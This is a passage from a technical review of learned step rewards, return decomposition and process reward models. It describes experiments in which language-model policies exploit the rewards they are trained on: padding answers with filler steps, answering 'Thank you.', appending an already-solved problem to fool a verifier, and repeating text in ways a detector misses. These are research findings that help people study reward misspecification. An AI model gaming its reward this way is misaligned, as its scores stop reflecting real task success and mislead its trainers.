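Adding the counts so far to the state would restore the Markov property, but the prediction would still fail. The all-B policy soon reaches a state with five B steps, which no training episode contains, so the step-level ratio becomes infinite. Step-level coverage can therefore look good or bad depending on what the state includes.

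A buffer filled during training can break the same assumption in a less artificial way. Suppose each episode has two steps, and half of the stored episodes come from a policy that always takes action X, the other half from one that always takes Y. Each policy chooses from the current state alone, but in the combined data the second action also depends on the first, because the two always match. A model can overvalue X and undervalue Y by 1 at the first step, make the opposite errors at the second, and still fit every return. A new policy that takes X and then Y has a step-level ratio of 2, but the model overestimates its return by 2.

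Return decomposition stores episodes from many successive policies during training, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Jia and colleagues leave this case to future work. Random exploration should help, because it varies the steps independently of each other. Their lemma still applies if one of the policies that generated the episodes covers the new policy by itself, but the bound worsens as that policy's share of the episodes shrinks.

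### Two results that seem to disagree

Zhan and colleagues study rewards fitted to preferences between pairs of episodes rather than to returns, and they appear to prove the opposite of Jia and colleagues. They show that for episodes of two or more steps, a bounded step-level ratio does not guarantee a good policy, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards. In the worst case, the loss stays above a fixed level however many comparisons the learner collects. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that whole-episode coverage is essential when learning from a fixed set of preferences.

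But Jia and colleagues extend their own theorem to preferences and again need only step-level coverage. The results probably differ because they assume different sources of data. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over episodes, including ones in which the choices at different steps depend on each other, whereas Jia and colleagues require a single policy that acts on the current state. The two-step buffer above shows that this difference alone can change whether step-level coverage is enough. If this explanation is right, whole-episode coverage is the safe requirement for arbitrary data, and step-level coverage is sufficient when the actions vary independently given the state.

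The weaker requirement helps little with language models. Their state is usually the whole text so far, so the final state contains the entire episode. Jia and colleagues point out that the step-level ratio then essentially becomes the whole-episode ratio. A reward model that reads only a summary of the text might avoid this, but only if the summary contains everything that matters for either the reward or the next step.

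The assumption that the score is a sum over steps also matters. Ren and Xie consider a score that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as with a proof, where one false step makes the whole worthless. They show that when the step-level ratio is at most 2 and the task has no randomness, any learner working from fixed data may need a number of episodes that grows as 2^T. For 20 steps, their bound implies that getting the expected loss below ⅛ can take more than 260,000 episodes.

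### Losing return without any estimation error

A process reward model that scores steps by their value can mislead a policy even when its scores are exact, and not only by rewarding padding. Jia and colleagues construct a task with returns between 0 and 1 in which the step rewards are the exact action values of some policy μ. The policy that maximises the sum of these values falls at least ⅓ short of the best return, a loss that comes from neither poor coverage nor a bad fit.

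They also prove that the *advantage*, which is the action value minus the average value of the state under μ, is a safe alternative. Its expected sum along the episodes of a policy π is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) is the same for every π, the policy with the largest expected sum of advantages also has the highest true return. When a language model gets a single score at the end of an episode, AgentPRM calls the advantage "progress".

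The policy μ can even be an outdated version of the model, because the identity holds for any fixed μ. However, the advantages must be accurate on the steps the new policy takes. Jia and colleagues bound the loss when the advantages are estimated, and their bound again grows with the square root of a step-level coverage ratio, this time for the policy that the data cover worst.

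## What has been observed when policies were trained on learned step rewards?

Detecting reward exploitation in an experiment requires plotting the policy's predicted return and its true return from the same training run. The studies of return decomposition on simulated robots plot only the true return. Their curves mostly rise, so the reconstructed rewards were good enough to learn from, but we can't tell whether the predicted return rose even faster. A brief dip in the true return could be exploitation that the next update of the reward model corrected, or it could be noise. Plotting the predicted return as well would take little compute, since adding up r̂ over a new episode requires only one pass through the reward model.

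The available evidence therefore comes mostly from other learned rewards, some fitted to outcomes and some to other kinds of label. When predicted reward rises and true return falls, the two main possible causes are extrapolation error on unfamiliar steps and a *badly specified* reward, which would train the wrong behavior even if the model predicted every label perfectly. For example, a sum of values that rewards padding is badly specified. Data from the new policy can correct extrapolation error but not a bad specification, however much data is collected.

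### Step rewards fitted to comparisons of clips

The closest evidence from control tasks uses people's comparisons instead of returns. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip showed better behaviour. Their model gives every step a reward. If G₁ and G₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

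exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

The labels constrain only the difference between the total rewards of two clips, so, like returns, they leave it ambiguous how much reward each step should get. The ambiguity is smaller than with returns because a clip contains far fewer steps than an episode.

People normally keep comparing clips from the latest policy, but Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward only to comparisons from early in training. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so rallies went on almost forever. This is probably because early policies lose most of their points, so their clips show many lost points and few won ones. The reward model could then learn that losing a point is bad, but had little evidence that winning one is good. If so, the problem was a shortage of data rather than a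 bad specification, since people would have preferred clips of won points if they had seen enough of them.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined such comparisons with human demonstrations in nine Atari games. They reported some cases of reward hacking, a common name for reward exploitation. They also froze learned reward models and trained new policies on them. This is a harder test than checking whether the original policy did well, because the original policy and the reward model were trained together. The reward model only had to be right about the behaviour that policy produced during training.

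*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is based entirely on this test. The policy that trains alongside the reward model is called the *sampler*, and a new policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward is called the *relearner*. A program used the formula above to generate the comparisons from the true reward, so the labels were correct apart from random noise.

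In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning and five relearners per run. Samplers trained for longer earned higher true returns, but the relearners, new policies trained on the resulting rewards, earned lower ones. In an example dataset from the eight-million-step setting, nearly all the clips showed high-reward running, whereas with one million steps they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out moving at random. If they are right, a policy can start outside the training distribution as well as leave it by improving.

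The true reward in HalfCheetah is essentially a linear function of the reward model's inputs, and the labels came from that reward, so misspecification is an unlikely cause. However, the curves show only the relearners' true return, which would look the same whether the policy exploited the learned reward or the learned reward failed to guide an unskilled policy.

A smaller experiment, in a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, removes this doubt. The agent earns reward for being in the inside room, and the sampler mostly stays there, so the data hardly cover the outside room. McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training a relearner by trial and error, so poor training can't explain a poor result. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns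 near zero. Maps of the learned reward show that the networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards to outside states, and if such a state outranked the inside room, the computed policy went there. Because the true reward of every state is known, these maps show the extrapolation error directly.

Relearners trained on the average of five reward networks all did at least as well as their samplers. The average varied less in rarely visited states, so it had fewer spurious peaks. Training the sampler for longer made no significant difference in the grid tasks, so the result from HalfCheetah may not apply elsewhere.

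### A household agent whose success rate fell

Language-model agents provide more direct evidence, because the rewards come from outcomes and both curves are on one plot. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types up to 30 commands to do a household task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The game scores only success or failure at the end. Both the policy and the process reward model started from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. The method is called AgentPRM, but it is separate from the AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues.

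The training loop has three stages:

1. Run the current policy many times on the same tasks, and group the runs that share a history and the next action. The average discounted outcome of each group is the label for that action, an estimate of its action value.
2. Fit the process reward model to these labels.
3. Train the policy to prefer actions with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the runs.

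With a reward model fitted to 10,000 runs, the policy's success rate began to fall after about 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%. The process reward on validation data kept rising throughout.

A bad specification probably doesn't explain the fall. The policy update compares the values of possible actions in the same situation and doesn't sum them over the episode, so longer episodes earn nothing extra. If the values were exact, preferring higher-valued actions in every situation could not lower the expected return, a standard result known as policy improvement. The argument isn't conclusive, because in practice the update raises an average over stored situations, and a neural network can get worse in some of them while the average rises. Still, errors in the reward model are the more likely cause.

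Choudhury names two possible sources of these errors. The policy may have drifted too far from the runs used to fit the reward model, or there may have been too few runs to begin with. If a history and action occur together only once, their label is the result of a single game, which depends more on luck than on the action. To investigate, Choudhury fitted reward models to 10,000 and to 70,000 runs, but the plot of process reward against success covers only the 10,000-run case, so the experiment doesn't show whether seven times as much data prevents the fall or only delays it.

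Another experiment suggests that noise from scarce data matters. In a run with 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from about 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then replaced each label with an equal mix of the action value and the advantage under a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time. The advantage estimates came from 70,000 runs of that policy. With the mixed labels, success rose steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%. But the mix changed the meaning of the label as well as its noise, so either change could explain the improvement.

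Choudhury also repeated the cycle three times, with new runs and a refitted reward model in each round. On 134 games unlike those in training, the success rate was 64.9% before the first round, then 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. The last gain amounts to three games. Success levelled off within each round and rose again with the refitted reward model. Choudhury attributes the levelling off to the policy exploiting the reward model beyond its training distribution. The paper gives the number of runs per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another, and it doesn't state which round the falling curve comes from, so the two results are hard to combine.

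Choudhury fitted several reward models to different parts of the data to see whether they would disagree once exploitation began. The predicted reward rose for all of them, so tracking even the lowest prediction would not have revealed the exploitation. The predictions may still have diverged as they rose, but the paper doesn't report their spread.

### Step scores that pay for filler

A badly specified reward can do more damage, and do it sooner. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on mathematics problems. They rewarded the policy for a correct final answer (the success reward) and added the sum of its process scores. They fitted the process reward model to hard outcome labels, which marked a step as correct if at least one of eight completions reached the right answer.

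The base model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the process scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and later got worse. Solutions became much longer and had many more steps.

One of these solutions begins with short, vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9, and continues with steps of a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave these later steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but the scores were still positive, and the total reached 146. In the main training runs, a correct answer was worth 5 and the process scores had a weight of 1. At 0.15 per step, 34 filler steps therefore add more reward than a correct answer.

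A perfect reward model would probably have made things worse. A step is labelled 1 if at least one of eight attempts to solve the problem from that point succeeds, and adding an emoji doesn't prevent that. Correct labels for filler would therefore often be 1, several times the model's score. The rule is also lenient towards real mistakes, since a step that leaves a one-in-five chance of success would still be labelled 1 about 83% of the time. So the reward was badly specified, and the model's errors, if anything, reduced the reward for filler.

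Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem without training a policy. They padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step in the middle or repeating the last sentence. Padding adds nothing, so a sound reward should not be higher for the padded version. The summed process scores rose sharply with nonsense steps and with repeated middle steps. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step didn't remove the incentive to pad. With either that penalty or length normalisation, a solution with a sufficiently repetitive ending still scored higher than the original.

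They then proposed two changes to the reward:

- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. Good steps earn nothing and bad steps cost something, so extra steps can never raise the total.
- *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets zero, because the success reward covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score.

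Suppose the process scores of a four-step solution are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 (invented numbers). Under Delta, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. The rewards from any later step before the last onwards add up to that step's score, so each of these steps still gets feedback on its own quality. Delta subtracts the next step's score, whereas the progress reward of Xi and colleagues subtracts the previous value.

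| Reward used with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 |
| Success + summed process scores, after 1 pass | 11.16 |
| Success + standardised process scores, after 2 passes | 29.66 |
| Success + standardised process scores, after 5 passes | 12.36 |
| Success + Clip | 30.30 |
| Success + Delta | 30.68 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

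Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse, while Clip and Delta both prevented it. Once the exploit was gone, the process reward added less than a percentage point to what the success reward achieved alone. The gains were larger when the model sampled its answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next word, but still only about one point for this model.

### The same reward model under a sum and under a minimum

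If the fault lies in how training combines the scores, changing only the combination should change the outcome. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Its labels came from people who judged whether individual steps were correct, so it is indirect evidence about rewards inferred from outcomes, although the way scores combine doesn't depend on where they came from.

Their reward model was good by the usual tests. On ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution, it scored slightly above the best result reported until then. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways. In one, each step received credit for the sum of its own score and all later ones. In the other, the credit depended on the lowest score. To get this from ordinary training code, they multiplied each score rᵢ by a weight,

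exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), with T = 0.1,

which is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the rest. For scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, the plain sum is 1.0 and the weighted sum is about −0.4. Another step that scores 0.8 would raise the plain sum to 1.8 and leave the weighted sum where it was.

Training on the sum of the step rewards collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. When the minimum step reward was used instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average score rose to 49.3.

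Cheng and colleagues trace the early collapse to solutions that discuss the problem but never solve it. Their example has three steps introducing the approach, then six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The reward model correctly gives the wrong steps negative scores. Summing the scores makes the introductory steps more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, and the policy eventually learns to write only the introduction. The scores in this example were reasonable, so the problem came from summing them. Summing also caused the filler in Gao and colleagues' experiment, although it made those solutions longer instead of ending them early.

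Using the minimum of the step scores delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. In the plotted run, the success rate dropped sharply at training step 270 while the process reward rose, and this eventually happened in every run that relied on the process reward alone. The policy had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and these responses received high scores. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the reward model, which reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing whether anything follows. The high scores could be extrapolation error, since a birthday greeting is an unusual answer to a mathematics problem. They could also result from a bad specification, since taking the minimum of the scores does not require the response to contain a solution. The reward model learned to judge whether a step is correct, and a person asked the same question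 might find nothing incorrect about "Thank you."

Adding rewards for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this late collapse and raised the average test score to 53.3. Most of the increase came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Scores on the other four tests changed by at most 3.3 points. The evidence that these rewards stabilise training is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the best policy.

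Two further failures in the same study had different causes. In one, the policy learned to put its whole answer into a single, very long step. Policy training subtracts a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and one version of the baseline subtracted the average score once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The incentive to use fewer steps came from this update rule, not from the reward model or the minimum.

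The other failure was a rapid collapse in a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled. At step 361, the policy produced its first long, repetitive responses with correct final answers, which the answer checker accepted because it looks only at the final answer. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had crashed. Each step used 512 responses, so the collapse took only about 2,500 responses. Cheng and colleagues say that the process reward model missed the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it, which would make this a case of extrapolation error. They also tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those responses no reward, but the policy then repeated itself in ways that the program did not detect.

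### When the reward comes from a written verdict

The reward models so far output a number directly. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes its judgment of each step as text and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained such verifiers without using known correct answers. For its best reward models, another language model checked every solution 16 times, and each step was labeled correct or incorrect by majority vote. This evidence is again indirect, because the labels are a model's judgments rather than outcomes.

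These rewards worked well when used carefully. One version rewarded only a positive final verdict and enforced a strict format. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewarding correct answers. As a control, Rahman and colleagues also trained a policy on coin-flip rewards, and it did not improve. A learned reward can therefore remain useful throughout training and even outperform the true reward, at least in runs of this length.

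All three verifiers failed without the format rules. With the two that scored individual solution steps, the policy reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while its test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The third, which gave only a final verdict, worked until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that it had already solved, and the verifier approved the response based on the appended solution. The format rules stopped this by allowing only one answer and nothing after it.

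This is probably extrapolation error, because the verifiers had learned from solutions to one problem at a time. But better training might not have helped. The language model that supplied the labels might have made the same mistake, in which case the verifier was predicting those labels correctly.

Other exploits came from the formulas that turned step judgments into rewards. One formula was

reward = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict,

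where the verdict is 1 or 0. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, each of them correct. In one example, a solution of 19 steps at training step 80 had grown to 39 steps by training step 270. If both versions contained exactly one wrong step, the longer one would earn only 0.01 more. But the training algorithm compares 16 solutions to the same problem, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. When all 16 get the same verdict, the fraction of correct steps is the only thing that distinguishes them, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a tiny advantage into a strong training signal.

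A formula borrowed from earlier work had the opposite effect. It divided the reward for each correct step by the number of steps in the solution, so a correct step was worth 1 in a one-step solution and 1/20 in a 20-step solution. The policy learned to put the whole solution into one step. Since small changes to the formula pushed the number of steps in opposite directions, a badly specified reward is the natural explanation for both results.

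A third method had both faults. It used the verifier's judgment of each step, but rewarded correct steps only in successful solutions and punished wrong steps only in failed ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this formula let solutions keep growing. The verifier could not judge the longer solutions reliably and marked few steps as wrong, so the method had little to filter out.

### How to tell extrapolation from a badly specified reward

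The explanations above rest mostly on reading examples of what the policy wrote. A more reliable method is to give the exploited episodes new labels:

1. Save episodes from the policy before and after its true return falls.
2. Label their steps with the procedure that produced the training labels, for example by finishing each partial solution many times or by asking the same kind of human grader.
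3. Combine these fresh labels with the formula used in training, such as a sum or a minimum.
4. Check whether the resulting score rises or falls between the two policies.

If the score from fresh labels rises, even a perfect reward model would have favoured the worse policy, so the reward is badly specified. If it falls while the model's own score rises, the model's errors are responsible. The numbers in this example are invented:

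| Average per episode | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Score from the reward model | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Score from fresh labels, if the reward is badly specified | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Score from fresh labels, if the model is wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For the household agent, the labels are action values of the policy that produced the original runs. Relabeling an action chosen by the later policy would therefore require replaying the game up to that action and having the old policy finish it, many times. Having the new policy finish would measure the new policy's action values instead, which may differ because the new policy may be better or worse at recovering from the same action.

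A reward model can overrate a later policy's actions without extrapolating, because the optimizer's curse would inflate their scores even if they were all of a familiar kind. To separate the two causes, we can also relabel held-out actions from the old policy that received equally high scores. If these are overrated by the same amount, the later policy has found errors the model already made on familiar actions. Any additional overrating of the later policy's actions comes from the change in behaviour.

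Some of this additional error can occur on steps that look familiar, as in Qu and colleagues' light switch example. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a learned reward favors braking when a brake indicator on the dashboard is lit. New labels reveal the mistake once a policy reaches steps where the indicator and the good reasons for braking no longer occur together.

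None of the language-model studies above reports new labels for the episodes where the policy exploited the reward model. Gao and colleagues come closest with their padded solutions, which show that the total reward rises even when the solution gets no better, but their test doesn't include labels for the filler steps. McKinney and colleagues didn't need to relabel anything in their two-room experiment because they had the true reward of every state.

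Return decomposition needs a different test, because its labels are returns and nobody can relabel a single step. We can instead refit the same model on old and new episodes together and check the return residuals on held-out episodes from both policies. If the residuals are small, some assignment of step rewards explains both kinds of behaviour, and the earlier model went wrong because it lacked data. This would happen in the A, B, C example, where one new episode with 3 A, 5 B and 4 C steps has a return of 9 instead of 12, which shows that an A step is worth 3 more than a B step.

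If the residuals stay large however much data we add, the problem lies in the model or in the assumption that the return is a sum of step rewards. For example, if a single collision fails a drive, the score is 1 for no collisions and 0 for one or more. A fixed reward per collision cannot fit this score. With equal numbers of drives with zero, one and two collisions, the best fit predicts 0.83, 0.33 and −0.17, and more drives in the same proportions would not improve it. Recording in the state whether a collision has already happened would help. The model could then subtract 1 for the first collision and nothing for later ones, so the score would be a sum of step rewards.

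## Does refitting the reward as the policy changes solve the problem?

Return decomposition methods normally refit the reward model throughout training. Ren and colleagues expect each repetition of the training loop to bring the reconstructed rewards closer to the real objective, but a refit that corrects the estimate for one step can worsen the estimate for another.

### Refitting in the A, B, C example

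In the A, B, C example, every stored episode contains four steps of each type. The estimated rewards are 0.3 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.2 for C, so the policy learns to take B at all 12 steps, although only A steps earn any reward.

Suppose the learner adds these all-B episodes to its data and refits. Their return of 0 means b = 0. The old episodes still require a + b + c = 3, so a + c must rise from 1.5 to 3, but the returns don't determine how to divide the extra 1.5 between A and C. If the refit chooses the estimates closest to the old ones that fit all the returns, as gradient descent does when it starts from the old estimates, A and C gain 0.75 each. C now has the highest estimate, so the policy switches to C at every step and again earns nothing. The next refit sets c to 0, and only the true rewards then fit all the returns.

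| Estimates for A, B, C | Policy with the highest predicted return | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 1.5, 1.2 | all B | 18 | 0 |
| 1.05, 0, 1.95 | all C | 23.4 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 0 | all A | 36 | 36 |

Correcting B increased the error on C from 1.2 to 1.95, and the policy immediately switched to C. The learner ended up with the best policy, but its true return first fell from 12 to 0 and stayed there for two rounds.

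More types of step can mean more wasted rounds. Suppose only one of 100 types, A, has any true reward, and A starts with the lowest estimate. Suppose also that the first episodes contain every type equally often. Each refit then sets the estimate for one worthless type to 0 and raises the estimates for all untried types by the same amount. A's estimate stays the lowest among them, so the policy tries the other 99 types first.

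If the policy changes less between refits, it loses much less return before its mistake is corrected. If it replaces only one A step with a B step before the refit, its return falls from 12 to 9. The nearest estimates that fit both returns are (2.4, −0.6, 1.2). These are still wrong, but they rank A first, so the policy can move to all A without losing any more return. It loses 3 points per episode for one round, instead of 12 points per episode for two rounds.

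### When refitting can go round in circles

The estimates in the table above cannot return to an earlier value once they have moved away from it. Each refit moves them to the nearest point that fits the returns, and the true rewards also fit every return. By Pythagoras' theorem, each refit therefore reduces the sum of the squared errors by the squared length of the move. Here the sum falls from 10.98 to about 7.6 and then to 0. To return to an earlier estimate, the sum would have to rise again. This argument holds even if the learner discards its old episodes after every refit, but it requires noise-free returns that are sums of step rewards.

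It also covers models whose estimates share parameters, as long as the model is linear in those parameters and some setting gives exactly the true rewards. If no setting does, refitting can cycle. Suppose a very limited model has a separate estimate for A but ties the other two together with a single parameter w:

b = 1 + w and c = 1 − w.

Since b + c is always 2, the original episodes give a = 1. If w starts at 0.5, B has the highest estimate and the policy takes only B. Refitting on the new episodes alone gives w = −1, so b = 0 and c = 2, and the policy switches to C. The next refit gives w = 1, so b = 2 and c = 0, and the policy switches back to B. It keeps alternating between B and C, with a predicted return of 24 and a true return of 0. Keeping the old episodes would not help, because either b or c is always at least 1, so a can never exceed both.

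Neural networks are much more flexible than this model, but an update that corrects one of their estimates can still disturb others. The argument about squared errors doesn't apply to neural networks because they are nonlinear. A temporary loss of return would be hard to spot in the published curves for randomized return decomposition (RRD), because Ren and colleagues average 30 runs and smooth each curve over the ten most recent evaluations. Evaluations are 10,000 steps apart, so ten of them span about 100 full-length episodes, and a collapse that lasted 20 episodes in one run would barely show.

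### Outdated values, rewards and episodes

The critic, which estimates future reward, also has to adapt after each refit. When a refit lowers b from 1.5 to 0, the critic's estimates for B and for the steps leading to it are still too high, so the policy keeps taking B until those estimates fall. The same lag delays the policy's next mistake, the move to C.

Soft actor-critic, which RRD uses on simulated robots, deliberately adds some lag. Its critic learns from targets that come partly from a slowly changing copy of itself. With RRD's settings, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic, so closing half of a fixed gap takes about 140 updates. At one update per step, that is a small part of a 1,000-step episode, but a change in reward also has to spread back through the critic's estimates for earlier steps.

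Storing reconstructed rewards in the buffer would cause a much longer lag. If RRD did this, a B step saved with a reward of 1.5 could keep distorting the critic's training until about a thousand newer episodes had replaced the old ones. *Relabelling* avoids this by recomputing the stored steps' rewards with the current r̂. RRD does so automatically, because it computes each reward only when it updates the critic. Relabelling gives the critic the latest estimates but adds no new information about the true reward.

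Stored returns never go out of date, since an old episode's return is still what that episode earned. RUDDER's predictions partway through an episode can, however, because they depend on the policy that will finish it. If an early policy often picked up the key in the treasure room and then got lost, its episodes lower the predicted return after picking up the key, even if the current policy would go straight to the door.

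Ren and colleagues state that RUDDER's return prediction requires on-policy samples (episodes from the current policy). They give this requirement and the difficulty of long-term prediction as reasons RRD learned faster than RUDDER, but they don't test the requirement's effect separately. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues' implementation of RUDDER replays stored episodes, so its predictions can mix the returns expected under old and new policies.

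A large buffer also slows corrections to r̂. If RRD's reward model gets one update per robot step, as the settings suggest, it gets 1,000 updates during a full-length episode. Each update draws four of roughly a thousand stored episodes, so the newest episode is drawn about four times before the next one arrives, each time with only 64 of its 1,000 steps. In the settings for Atari video games, the learner makes one update for every four steps and draws a single subset of 32 steps. The reward model then processes 8 stored steps per new step, compared with 256 for the robots.

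Favouring recent episodes would speed up corrections, but the reward model could lose what it learned from older ones. More reward updates per policy update would let r̂ settle before the policy uses it. However, the estimates (1.05, 0, 1.95) already fit every return available at that point, so further updates on the same episodes would not correct the error on C. Correcting it requires new episodes in which the number of C steps differs.

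### What the two-speed convergence proof guarantees

If the reward model and the policy keep changing in response to each other, they may never settle. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which they will settle. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a common training algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update.

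Let θ be the parameters that determine the policy, and ω the parameters of the critic or, in RUDDER, of the network that redistributes the return. After each sampled episode, the updates are

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − a(n) · ĥₙ and ωₙ₊₁ = ωₙ − b(n) · f̂ₙ,

where ĥₙ and f̂ₙ are noisy estimates of the gradients of the two losses. The step sizes a(n) and b(n) must shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. In addition, a(n) must shrink faster than b(n), so the policy has to change ever more slowly relative to the reward model. For example, a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = 1/n^0.6 satisfy these conditions. After 100,000 updates, the policy's step size is a hundredth of the reward model's.

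With this separation, the policy changes so little that the reward model can settle almost as if the policy were fixed. In the long run, the policy then follows the same path as if the reward model had fully settled after every policy change.

The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and no discounting. The two networks can be deep, but they must be smooth and must not share weights. Holzleitner and colleagues also assume that, for any fixed policy, the reward model's loss has only finitely many points where the gradient is zero, all of them isolated local minima. Near such a minimum, the policy's loss must have a single local minimum.

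The assumption of isolated minima is hard to reconcile with credit ambiguity. In the original A, B, C data, every set of estimates with a + b + c = 3 minimises the loss, so the minima form a plane. The policies in the proof would not keep producing such data, because they choose every action with some probability. Even so, a large network can usually fit the same data with many different weights, so its minima need not be isolated either. A penalty on large weights could single out one minimum, but the proof's penalty terms fade to zero. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that a fully rigorous justification of their assumptions would need further analysis of gradient descent.

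Under these assumptions, both sets of parameters converge to a local minimum near their starting point. This does not guarantee an optimal policy, or even a good one. For PPO, the policy's loss is the negative of the true return plus the fading penalties. For RUDDER, the loss instead measures how closely a network's estimated action values match the redistributed rewards on episodes from a fixed policy. The estimated values can fit these rewards as well as any nearby parameters allow, even if the resulting policy has a low return.

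A loop can also settle on a poor policy because it stops collecting the data that would improve the policy. In the example, suppose the true rewards were (3, 1, 0), the model estimated (0.5, 1, 0), and the policy always took B. The predicted and true returns would both be 12, so the return residual would be 0 and refitting would have no error to correct. No other policy would have a higher predicted return, although taking A at every step would earn 36. A policy that occasionally took A would reveal the underestimate, but this could take a very long time if A were rare.

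The proof also doesn't establish how fast the rewards converge or limit how much return the policy can lose before they do. In the original A, B, C loop, the policy loses all of its return twice before the rewards converge to exactly the right values.

The theorem doesn't cover RRD, because RRD trains separate networks for the reward, the critic and the policy, and fits rewards to old episodes as well as new ones. Its learning rates are also constant. They are the same for every network on the simulated robots, while on Atari the reward model's rate is 4.8 times that of the network that estimates action values. The proof requires a faster reward model, but a fixed ratio of learning rates doesn't meet its condition.

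### PRIME: frozen and updated rewards compared

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compare frozen and updated step rewards while training a language model. Updating a process reward model usually takes a lot of resources. They estimate that deriving step labels from sampled completions takes about ten times as many samples as scoring whole responses. Their method, PRIME, needs only the outcome of each response to update the reward model, and this is already collected to train the policy.

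PRIME's reward model is itself a language model. It compares the probability it gives each token (a word or part of a word) with the probability from a fixed reference model:

r̂(token) = β · log(p_φ(token) / p_ref(token)), with β = 0.05.

Here p_φ comes from the model being trained and p_ref from the reference. If the rewards over a response sum to G, the predicted probability that the response is correct is 1/(1 + exp(−G)). PRIME fits this prediction to the observed outcomes. It is therefore a form of return decomposition in which the token rewards add up to the predicted log-odds of success instead of the return itself.

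The division of credit among tokens remains ambiguous, because the outcome constrains only the sum G. For a predicted success chance of 88%, G must be 2, so the logarithms must add up to 40. A 500-token response would reach that total if each token were about 8% more likely than under the reference. Concentrating the whole difference in a few tokens would give the same prediction.

Each round of training works as follows:

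1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems, and a program scores the answers.
2. The learner drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model assigns a reward to every token and then trains on the new outcomes.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the token rewards and the outcome scores.

To test the effect of updating, Cui and colleagues first trained a reward model on 500,000 additional examples generated by other language models. They used it in two runs, freezing it in one and updating it in the other, and measured how well its total rewards distinguished correct from incorrect responses. The frozen model started with high accuracy but became less accurate as the policy trained, while the updated model became more accurate. The policy trained with the updated model also did better.

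In a third run, the reward model started as a copy of the policy's starting model, without training on the additional examples. It initially gave every token a reward of 0 because it was identical to the reference, yet this run produced the best policy of the three. Cui and colleagues suggest that this reward model suffered less from distribution shift because it had learned only from the policy's own responses. If so, earlier training on responses that did not come from the policy can make a reward model worse, even when it continues to learn from new data.

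This version also did better than training on outcomes alone. The starting model averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming tests. After 240 training steps, the average was 36.9% with outcome scores alone and 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. Continually refitted step rewards can therefore be useful for hundreds of updates, but this experiment didn't compare them with frozen step rewards.

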